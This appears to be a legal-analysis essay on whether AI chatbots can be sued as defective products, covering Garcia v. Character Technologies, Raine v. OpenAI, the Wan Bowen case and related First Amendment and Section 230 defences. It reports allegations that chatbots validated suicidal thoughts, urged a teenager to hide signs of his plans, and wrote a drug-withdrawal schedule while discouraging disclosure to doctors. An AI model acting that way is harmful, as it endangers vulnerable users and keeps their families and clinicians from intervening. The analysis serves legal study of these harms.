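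In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit also distinguished an app's design from its content, though for a different purpose. A Snapchat filter printed the user's speed on a photo, and three young men died when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour. Their parents claimed that Snap had designed the filter negligently, knowing that users drove fast to record high speeds. Snap invoked Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The court held that the law did not apply because the parents were suing over Snap's own design, not anyone's post. It did not decide whether Snapchat was a product under state law, but its ruling gave lawyers a way to sue over an app's design without attacking its content.

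### What the social media trials decided

Thousands of lawsuits against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok now follow that approach. The plaintiffs blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive use and the depression or eating disorders that came with it (*Snapchat settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

The judges in charge of the two largest groups of cases disagreed, before any trial, about whether product liability covers social media. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who handles the California state cases in Los Angeles, dismissed the product liability claims in October 2023 but let the negligence claims go ahead, as she recalled in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). Carrier Management (2023) quotes her view that product liability was "created in a different era to solve different problems". She also noted that social media are not tangible. The federal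 judge handling the parallel cases in northern California declined to ask whether a whole platform was a product. She examined each feature the plaintiffs criticised and found the alleged defects comparable to defects in tangible goods.

The federal judge's method seems better. A service can include things that work like products, and it matters little to an injured user whether a faulty parental control was sold as a physical product or came with an account. But Kuhl's ruling governed the first case to reach a jury.

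K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who had used the apps since childhood, brought that case. In March 2026, after a seven-week trial, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew that the design was dangerous and failed to warn of it (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). The jurors awarded $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. The court had already held that the platforms were not products, so the product claims never reached the jury, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) was therefore wrong to present this as the first time a jury had found that social media apps should be treated as defective products.

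The day before, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, which also doesn't depend on whether an app is a product. The judge in Los Angeles refused in June to overturn the K.G.M. verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies had said they would appeal. The plaintiffs in the next Los Angeles test cases settled or dropped their claims. Snap, the last defendant in the autumn trial, settled two days before opening statements, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). So the only Los Angeles verdict shows that a jury will hold a company liable for addictive design, but it doesn't settle whether an app is a product.

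### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The fullest ruling on a chatbot comes from a Florida lawsuit against Character Technologies, a company founded by two former Google engineers. It runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to chatbots that play fictional or famous people. Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with a character he believed he loved. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google for negligence, product liability and other wrongs.

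In May 2025, Conway ruled on the defendants' request to dismiss the case. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. A judge assumes at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death.

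She classed the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide in the complaint as content. The design choices were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report a problem or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering and saying "uhm". She added that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

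The distinction between ideas and design is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a social network. On a social network, users write the posts and the company designs the feed, but a chatbot's design also produces the content. Every harmful sentence depends on how somebody built the model, and if that were enough to make it a design defect, the exception for ideas would disappear. If instead every sentence counted as an idea, the chatbot would be a product with respect to its age checks and reporting buttons, but not the training that makes a model encourage a user's delusions. Much of a developer's safety effort goes into that training. Conway counted the chatbot's human mannerisms as design even though they appear only in its words, which suggests that some features of what a chatbot says can be design. But she didn't have to decide how far this goes.

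Conway's ruling on Google shows that product liability can extend to companies that supply parts of an AI system. Garcia alleged that the model underlying the app had been developed at Google, which then supplied the specialised computing that made it work. Conway held that, if this was true, Google could be liable as the maker of a component that it had helped to build into the finished product. Publishing general technical knowledge would not have been enough to make Google liable. A company that supplies a model to other businesses could face the same argument.

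Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia, partly because they had not directed their conduct at her. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal the ruling before trial, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) reports that Character.AI later settled. No jury will now decide whether the app was defective. The ruling that it can be a product stands, but no higher court has reviewed it. Other courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

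### The defence that chatbot output is speech

The First Amendment limits both the speech a legislature can forbid and the damages a court can award for speech. Character Technologies argued that its users' right to receive the chatbot's words defeated all of Garcia's claims. Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who were not allowed to buy from her. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's words were speech.

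Character.AI compared its chatbots to video game characters and to social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. Conway asked what the chatbots had in common with them. Games communicate ideas through plot and dialogue, and a social media company expresses a view by selecting posts. She found more help in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 case about content moderation. If a company decides to remove posts that take a certain position, an algorithm that removes them carries out the company's choice. If the company tells an AI model to remove whatever is "hateful" and leaves the meaning of that word to the model, perhaps no human being has made the choice. Conway thought that Character.AI's output looked more like the second case. She concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech at this stage, which left the question open.

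Supporters of free speech objected to the decision. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls it a mistake. FIRE, a free speech organisation, argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway ignored the developer's own rights. It says that people make expressive decisions when they code, train and fine-tune a model to produce the outputs they want, and that the model transmits the developer's expression. Garcia's lawyers had argued that the First Amendment protects speech and not a machine's predictions of text, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). They added that even if the output were speech, the First Amendment would not protect the kind that led to the boy's death.

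FIRE's argument is convincing when a developer trains a model to take a particular position on a political question, but it is less convincing when a chatbot sends one boy a message that nobody at the company chose or saw. The argument from users' rights is harder to dismiss, because people can learn from words no matter who or what produced them. A user who asks a chatbot about the history of school shootings loses a source of information if the developer, fearing lawsuits, has trained it to refuse.

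Even if courts accept that a chatbot's output is speech, the First Amendment defence will not block every claim. Damages for failing to check a child's age don't depend on anything the chatbot wrote. Judge Kuhl reasoned this way in 2023, when she held that the First Amendment did not bar the negligence claims against the social media companies. The defence could succeed against a claim that a chatbot encouraged suicide, because that claim does depend on what the chatbot wrote.

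### The Section 230 defence

Section 230 protects online service providers from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Kuhl applied it in the social media cases, ruling that a company cannot be negligent for allowing certain content to appear but can be liable for the way it designs its platform, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025).

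A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to Section 230's protection than Facebook does, because no other person wrote the chatbot's answer. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, suggesting that AI-generated text goes beyond choosing or arranging other people's material, but his remark was not a ruling. Stan writes that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots, but Conway's decision does not discuss Section 230.

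Some outputs will be harder to classify. A chatbot that copies a paragraph from a web page does much the same thing as a search engine. Users of Character.AI can also create their own characters by writing a name and description, and the company could argue that the user provided the character's words. Garcia alleged that even these characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, which would make the company at least partly responsible for what they say.

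The First Amendment and Section 230 defences also conflict. If the output is the developer's own expression, as FIRE argues, then it is not information from someone else, and Section 230 should not protect it. A developer can avoid the contradiction by basing its First Amendment defence only on its users' right to receive the output.

### OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product

OpenAI now faces this question in two states. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases in which users or their families allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. The court calls them the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, but in its filings there OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review.

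In Florida, survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University because the gunman had used ChatGPT. The widow of one victim claims negligence, defective design and failure to warn, among other things. Her complaint alleges that ChatGPT either failed "to connect the dots" between the gunman's questions or was never designed to recognise a threat, and that it should have alerted a human. In October 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three of the suits. It argues that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT can't be a product, much less a defective one (Field, 2026). The widow answered that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

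OpenAI treats the conversations as answers to factual questions, which puts the case close to *Winter* and the encyclopedia. Brown (2026) publicly defends this view in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, pointing out that people have many harmless reasons to ask how a gun works or when a campus building is busy, and that the gunman may have asked his questions in separate conversations. The widow treats the lack of threat detection as a missing safety feature, like the missing age check in *Garcia*. Her theory fits Conway's test better than a complaint about any single answer would. But a system that spots threats has to judge what users and the chatbot say to each other, so it is less clearly a matter of design than an age check is.

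The plaintiffs then amended their complaints, and OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them, according to a 25 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The court had not yet ruled on that request.

Past decisions don't allow a confident prediction. Ayanian says that courts have typically viewed software as a service, but the main case he cites is a 1984 dispute over sales tax on programs delivered as punch cards. A court's reasons for calling something a service in a tax case have little to do with who should pay for an injury. In a tentative California ruling, *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a judge wrote that the plaintiff could proceed by alleging that Uber's app was a product, and could be required to prove it later. The ruling came within weeks of Kuhl's decision the other way. The *Argast* judge also noted that a written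 ruling by a trial court has no precedential value, so the California judge with the ChatGPT cases is free to choose either view.

### Suing without the label

A plaintiff who fails to show that an AI system is a product can still sue for negligence, and K.G.M. won her case that way. The plaintiff must show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Florida law can make a hospital responsible for preventing a patient's suicide because the patient is in its custody, but in *Garcia* Conway rejected this basis for a duty because Character Technologies never had custody of Sewell. She accepted a duty based on the rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take care to reduce it, since Garcia had alleged that the company knew of the dangers when it released the app.

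Claims for failure to warn may also survive. At a hearing in 2024, Kuhl suggested that such claims are not strictly limited to products (Bloomberg Law, *Social Media Addiction Bid Gets Skeptical Judge Hearing*, 2024). State attorneys general can avoid the question of whether an AI system is a product by suing under consumer protection laws. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).

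A plaintiff who has to sue for negligence instead of product liability loses more in some states than in others. In states where a product case requires proof of a reasonable alternative design, he loses little against the developer, though he may no longer be able to collect from a company that merely sold the chatbot. In states where the test is what consumers expect, he loses the chance to win against a careful developer. He also has to show what the developer knew and what a careful company would have done differently, whereas in a product case he could concentrate on what the chatbot did.

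## Proving that a trained model was defective or carelessly built

A plaintiff who sues over a defective product or over carelessness has to show what was wrong with the AI system. This is harder than pointing to a loose rivet in a kettle, because nobody wrote the chatbot's harmful sentence and the developer may not know why its model produced it.

The lawsuit that Wan Bowen's parents filed in San Francisco on 27 October 2026 over her death shows how lawyers try to get round the difficulty of proving that a model was defective or carelessly built. Wan was a 31-year-old engineer who took 400 milligrams of the epilepsy drug lamotrigine a day. She was about to lose her job and worried that the drug would affect her speech in interviews. According to City News Service, her parents allege that in January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote her a day-by-day schedule for stopping the drug in about 25 days,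 and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died about two days after her last dose. Her neurologist told *The New York Times* that advising her to stop would have amounted to malpractice. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the model was an older one that it no longer offers. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The family's lawyers don't need to explain how the model came to write the schedule. They compare two rules in the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave and which instructions take priority. In the October 2025 edition, respect for creators' rights is a "root" rule, which neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override. ChatGPT should therefore refuse to print the full lyrics of a copyrighted song. The rule against giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice ranks lower. "Defendants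 knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," the lawyers wrote. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the family alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the death by making advice about prescriptions off-limits too.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI let users override its medical guidance, but under the October edition only a business that builds on the model can do that. The same edition has a root rule against advice that could cause someone immediate physical harm if it were wrong. OpenAI issued another edition in December 2025, which may have applied by the time Wan asked. But if the rules stayed much the same, the schedule broke an existing rule, and ranking the medical guidance higher would have helped only if the model followed high-ranking rules more reliably.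 The family's better argument is the allegation, described in Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026), that OpenAI enforced its copyright limits more rigorously than its limits on medical advice. To prove that, they will need OpenAI's records of training, testing and filtering.

### Part of the design or a departure from it

The best claim for a plaintiff would be a manufacturing defect, because the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. But such a defect is a departure from the intended design, and it is unclear what a trained model's intended design is.

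If the intended design is the finished model, a file of numbers that training has adjusted, then almost nothing departs from it, since every user gets an exact copy. The exceptions are mistakes in handling the copies, such as an engineer loading the wrong version onto the servers. If the intended design is instead what the developer wanted the model to do, every answer that violates OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a departure, and OpenAI would be liable for the harm that answer causes without any proof of fault. OpenAI concedes in the October edition that its "production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

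A court will probably reject the second view, which treats a departure from OpenAI's *Model Spec* as a manufacturing defect. The view has some merit, because the *Model Spec* is the nearest thing a trained model has to a blueprint, and one dangerous answer among 999 safe ones to the same question resembles one kettle in a thousand with a loose rivet. But a blueprint tells a factory how to build something, while the *Model Spec* mostly describes the result that OpenAI hopes for. Every manufacturer hopes its products will be safe, so if falling short of that hope were a manufacturing defect, no plaintiff would need to prove a bad design again.

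Plaintiffs' lawyers seem to expect little from manufacturing defect claims. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), another California case, alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, but no manufacturing defect. Adam Raine's parents made the same four claims in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) and alleged that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated their son's suicidal thoughts. Safety may not suffer much without manufacturing defect claims, because a developer that had to pay whenever its model broke its published rules would soon publish vaguer ones.

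### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, courts judge a design by how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be. Under the risk-utility test, they weigh the design's dangers against its benefits, considering what safer designs the maker could have used. A plaintiff in California can rely on either test. The California Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Elsewhere the plaintiff usually has to prove that the risks outweigh the benefits.

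On the first test, Wan's parents can argue that nobody expects a chatbot to plan a patient's withdrawal from an epilepsy drug and then praise her for refusing a blood test. When Wan described confusion and lost time that resembled her earlier seizures, the chatbot allegedly told her she was "absolutely not to worry". OpenAI can answer that it asks ChatGPT users to check important facts and that the chatbot is not a substitute for medical care. But in January 2026, the month Wan asked about stopping her drug, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a dedicated space for medical questions. That makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody expects sound answers to such questions.

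The family may not get to use this test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to cases in which ordinary people can judge from everyday experience how safe a product should be. When the question requires expert knowledge, such as how a car's frame should behave in a particular collision, the jury must weigh risks against benefits. A judge could allow the test on the ground that anyone knows what a safe reply to Wan would have been, or reject it on the ground that lay people cannot know how often a language model should be allowed to go wrong.

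The consumer expectations test also gives developers an incentive to keep expectations low. As people learn that chatbots make things up, they expect less of them, and a bad product becomes harder to prove defective. A company that advertises its safety work raises expectations and makes defects in its own products easier to prove.

The outcome of the second test depends a lot on which safer design the family proposes. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it keeps a small set of rules nobody can override and a larger set of defaults, to maximise users' freedom within safety limits. That freedom has value to users, more than 300 million of whom ask ChatGPT about health every week, according to OpenAI. If a ban on all medical answers deprived each of them of one cent's worth of useful information a week, the loss would be about $156 million a year. Some would also be harmed,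 for example because they didn't learn that two of their medicines interact.

A narrower rule does better. Suppose ChatGPT refused only requests for schedules for stopping prescribed drugs whose withdrawal can kill, and told the user to call the doctor. If 100,000 people a year ask for such a schedule, each refusal costs the user $20 in inconvenience, and the rule costs $3 million a year to build and test, the total cost is $5 million a year. If the rule saves two lives a year, and society values each at $10 million, it avoids $20 million of harm. These figures are invented. With them, the rule would break even at one life saved every two years. The calculation assumes that the model always follows the rule. If it wrote the schedule anyway half the time, the benefit would fall to $10 million.

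### Safer designs a plaintiff could propose

In states that require proof of a reasonable alternative design, the plaintiff must propose something more specific than a safer model. Four kinds of alternative have come up in the cases so far.

The simplest alternative design is a refusal rule. The Raines allege that from July 2022 to May 2024 OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". Five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". A maker's past use of a safeguard is excellent evidence that the safeguard was feasible. However, the old guideline, as the Raines reproduce it, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. That wording does not plainly support their claim that it forbade every conversation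 about suicide.

A second alternative is a monitor, a separate program that checks conversations and can stop them or alert someone. The Raines allege that OpenAI's own monitor flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no action followed. The company's defence would be that monitors raise false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged only 0.2% of messages, it would stop two million harmless ones in every billion. But this argument is much weaker against acting on 377 flags from the same account than against acting on one, because few harmless users would produce so many.

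If GPT-4o had learned to agree with its users too readily, a different training method would come closest to fixing the cause. It is also the hardest alternative to prove, because nobody knows what a differently trained GPT-4o would have said to Wan. Her family has an easier argument. EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice* reports that they cite an October 2025 document in which OpenAI found that its newer model, GPT-5, handled conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance more safely. OpenAI nevertheless kept GPT-4o available to ordinary users until 13 February 2026. GPT-5 was thus a safer alternative that the company was already selling, at least for those conversations, but the family would still have to show that it would have refused to write the schedule.

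Courts normally judge a design by what was possible when the maker sold the product, so a 2015 car is not defective merely because newer cars brake better. But OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and supplies it again with each conversation. If courts treat each conversation as a new sale, they will compare GPT-4o in a January 2026 conversation with other models available that month, not with those of May 2024, when it came out. Developers would then have a strong reason to retire old models, even ones that users like.

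The last alternative is a delayed release. The Raines allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved up GPT-4o's launch over the safety team's objections and cut months of testing. A delay alone does not make a product safer, so a plaintiff making a design claim must also show which flaw the extra months would have revealed and how the company would have fixed it. The allegation fits negligence better, because a jury can ask directly whether a careful company would have launched when OpenAI did.

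### Warnings

The Raines describe California's rule as a duty to warn of dangers that were "known or knowable" given the science of the time. OpenAI would struggle to deny that it knew of the danger in Wan's case, because the October *Model Spec* gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of the mistakes its models can make.

OpenAI told users to check important facts, but it didn't warn them in that notice that a model tends to agree with its users, or that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. The Raines allege that OpenAI admitted the problem with its safeguards only after they sued. They say a specific warning would have led them to restrict or watch their son Adam's use, and would have made Adam himself more sceptical.

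Warnings are so easy to add that a developer facing only failure-to-warn claims would add dozens and change nothing else. The *Restatement (Third)* therefore doesn't accept a warning as a substitute for a reasonably safe design. The duty to warn also covers knowable risks, so a developer cannot escape it simply by declining to run a test that others run.

### Reasonable care before there is a settled practice

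In a negligence case the jury could apply Hand's formula to the developer's precautions, but jurors seldom have the numbers the formula requires and usually start from what other companies do.

Following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. Learned Hand also decided the leading case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast. The captain of another tow had heard a radio forecast of worsening wind and taken shelter, but these tugs had no working receivers. Hardly any tug owners supplied them at the time. Hand held the tugs at fault anyway, because a set was cheap and reliable. He wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

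The decision matters for AI because only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they might all omit the same safeguard. If they all ran monitors but let no one act on the alarms, a jury could still find all of them careless. In practice, custom is likely to help a developer that does as much as its rivals and hurt one that does less. The Raines say a reasonable company would have tested thoroughly before launch, stopped conversations about suicide, verified ages and offered parental controls. OpenAI announced parental controls within weeks of their lawsuit, which suggests they were not very difficult to build.

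Published standards are of limited help. The best-known American one, the AI Risk Management Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2023, is voluntary. It tells organisations to identify, measure and manage risks, but doesn't say how often a model may give a dangerous answer. A developer can follow every step and still release a model that helps people stop taking their epilepsy drugs. Courts generally let jurors consider a company's breach of its own internal policies as evidence, but don't treat those policies as the legal standard. This is sensible, because otherwise companies with stricter rules would be easier to sue.

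The Wan family can avoid arguing about AI practice by claiming unlicensed medicine. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, that claim concerns the schedule that ChatGPT designed. Many courts presume or find negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and someone it protects suffers the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Jurors would then have to decide whether ChatGPT did a doctor's job, which they can understand without knowing how models are trained. *Winters v. OpenAI* includes a similar claim. In *AI in Health Care*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff warns hospitals that they could face the same charge if their AI tools move from supplying information to making clinical decisions.

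OpenAI can reply that legislatures wrote licensing laws for people. Its usage policy has also long included a warning about advice that requires a licence, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. The warning helps OpenAI if the jury thinks the users ignored it, but the jury could instead take it as evidence that the company knew the limit and let its own model exceed it, which would help the family.

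An accident can sometimes be evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a passer-by. He couldn't say what had gone wrong inside, but the court let the jury infer negligence because barrels don't usually fall out of windows when people handle them properly. American courts allow a similar inference about products that fail in a way that ordinarily results from a defect. This rule would suit a warehouse robot that suddenly drives into a wall better than a chatbot that makes a mistake, since even a carefully built model makes some. Repeated reassurance is harder to explain by chance. *The New York Times* found that Wan expressed concern at least 158 times about stopping the drug, and if she got the same comforting reply to most of these messages, a jury might reasonably infer that something was wrong with the model.

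Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use a system's built-in protections as a stand-in for the standard of care, so that harm can be traced to the people who chose them. This would give a jury something to examine even when nobody can explain a particular answer. But a jury could easily end up counting protections without asking whether they worked. It might credit OpenAI for having a monitor that, by the Raines' account, detected Adam's danger hundreds of times without protecting him.

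### The developer's own documents

A company's statements are generally admissible against it, and AI developers publish many. The Raines rely on three generations of OpenAI's behaviour rules, a social media post in which Altman said the company could relax its restrictions, and OpenAI's admission about long conversations. They have not needed secret memos to make a case that OpenAI removed a safeguard to keep users talking.

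Documents can also mislead when lawyers quote them selectively. The Raines quote a passage from OpenAI's February 2025 *Model Spec* that describes a "direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm", and they treat it as an admission that the approach was dangerous. Their quotation stops just before OpenAI explains that the model should obey users except in categories that require refusal or extra caution. A jury that read the whole passage might think OpenAI had considered the problem carefully, though it could still find that the company had solved it badly.

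Federal courts do not let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, because that could discourage defendants from making repairs. California has a similar rule for negligence cases, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. Neither rule covers the October 2025 comparison with GPT-5, because OpenAI published it before Wan asked about her drug.

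Critics of liability rightly worry that a company that looks for dangers creates evidence against itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a flaw that will cause $20 million of harm. A $1 million test would reveal the flaw for certain, and fixing it would cost $10 million. Society should want the test, because testing and fixing any flaw found would cost $6 million on average, while leaving the flaw alone would cost an average of $10 million in harm.

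Now suppose that a developer that never tested has a 40% chance of losing in court, because the plaintiff has no document showing that it knew of the flaw. Not testing then costs the developer only 0.5 × 0.4 × $20 million, or $4 million, so that is its cheapest choice. The most expensive choice is to test, find the flaw and release the model anyway, because the developer would almost certainly lose in court and might have to pay punitive damages too.

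In this example, testing would become the cheaper choice if courts treated the failure to run an obvious test as carelessness and developers who skipped one lost more than 60% of the time. Strict liability would also make testing cheaper, since the developer would pay the $20 million whether or not it knew about the flaw. Keeping safety reports secret, as hospitals can do with some reports of medical errors, would reduce the penalty for finding a flaw but make it harder for victims to prove that a company had ignored one. European law instead makes defendants disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumes a defect when they don't.

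Good records also protect a careful company. A developer that can show a jury which tests it ran, what they found and what it changed is in a far stronger position than one that has only its engineers' memories. Frank records are therefore riskiest for flaws that are expensive to fix, because the company may have no change to show, and these may be the most important flaws.

### Methods that experts dispute

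Experts don't agree on how to train a model to behave as intended, so asking twelve jurors to decide may seem absurd. Even the right reply to a suicidal user is in dispute. The Raines cite a group of clinicians who urged OpenAI to have ChatGPT say at once that it is not human and send the user to a person who can help. But in the October *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models never to quit such a conversation and lists a reply that changes the subject as a violation, though it also wants them to point users to crisis lines.

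Juries already decide disputed questions about drugs and car frames. The judge first checks whether each side's expert uses a reliable method, and the jury then decides whom to believe. Juries make mistakes, but in an AI case they only have to decide whether a particular alternative would have made a particular harm less likely at a reasonable cost, not which alignment method is best in general.

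Experts can repeat a test far more often in an AI case than in a car crash case. An expert can give a saved copy of a model the same message ten thousand times, with and without a new rule, and count the dangerous replies. The court would have to make the developer preserve the model and let the expert use it. But in a long conversation, each message from the user depends on the previous reply, so replaying Wan's messages to a safer model wouldn't show what she would have written to it. The expert would have to simulate the user, and the other side would challenge the simulation.

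An expert can test a refusal rule or a monitor in a few days. To test a different training method, she would have to train another model, perhaps at enormous cost. Lawsuits will therefore push developers mainly to add rules and filters around a model, and much less to change how they train it. Benjamin Schenck, one of the Wan family's lawyers, says they intend to "create a cost" for decisions that don't put consumers' safety first. In court, that cost will fall mainly on decisions that an expert can test or that somebody wrote down.

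Negligence law gives developers the least incentive to do research that goes beyond current practice. Suppose a developer already uses the best available methods, $20 million of expected harm remains, and $8 million of research would produce a method that halves it. Under negligence, a careful developer doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so the research saves it nothing. It could even lose money, because once the method exists, a jury may find it negligent for not using it. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the harm, so spending $8 million would save it $10 million. Shavell reached a similar conclusion about research into risks in 1992, finding that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to investigate, while the effect of negligence depends on how courts treat a company that did not investigate.

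Liability still gives developers some reason to work on safer methods. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a plaintiff can propose a design that no company has used, provided that the maker could reasonably have had it ready by the time of sale. This encourages ordinary development work, though not research whose outcome nobody can predict. Some safety research also pays for itself, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is easier to sell. And a company that invents a cheap safeguard and publishes it can expose its rivals to liability, since after *The T.J. Hooper* they can't defend themselves by saying that hardly anyone uses it yet. But the safeguard has to be cheap and proven, as the radio sets in that case were in 1928, and few methods for changing what a model has learned are cheap or proven.

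## Claims by users: causation, misuse and contract terms

A user who proves that a chatbot was defective must also prove that the defect caused his injury. The developer can then blame the user's conduct or point to the terms of service he accepted. Most of these arguments arise in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit by Adam Raine's parents.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. According to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*, he was soon confiding in it, and by late autumn he had told it that thinking about suicide calmed him. Between January and April 2025 his use grew from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300, and his messages about self-harm increased tenfold. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of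 his plans in his room so someone would try to stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep it hidden. He died on 11 April 2025.

His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Besides the claims over ChatGPT's design and missing warnings, they bring three others. A wrongful death claim compensates relatives for their own losses, such as a son's companionship. A survival action continues the claim Adam would have had if he had lived. The third claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a company to stop a practice and return money, but not to pay damages. The Raines also want a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

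OpenAI responded to the family's lawsuit in November 2025. Metz reports in *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death* that the company's lawyers argued that Adam's full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. They said he had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, that it had directed him to crisis lines and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had complained of asking people for help and being ignored. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI attributed the harm, "directly and proximately, in whole or in part", to Adam's own misuse and unauthorised use. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbade anyone to use ChatGPT for self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

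### The coordinated California cases

In November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven suits asked the California courts to put their cases and the Raines' before one judge. Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court agreed in *Order Re* (2026) and added four later suits. The combined proceeding is called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate claim and separate damages, but one judge decides their shared legal questions and supervises discovery for all of them.

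OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of Suzanne Adams's estate. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge could take over, and the Raines, who had sued first, had the most to lose from the delay.

The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that the cases involve the same defendants and the same version of the same product. The plaintiffs blame the same features, including a memory that stores personal details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to agree with the user, and constant prompts to keep talking. Their lawyers also expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the first eight cases concern the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48, only two of whom were minors.

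The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated suits against OpenAI at 33 on 1 December. Judge Ethan Schulman is now handling them. In August he approved a plaintiffs' leadership team of four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant.

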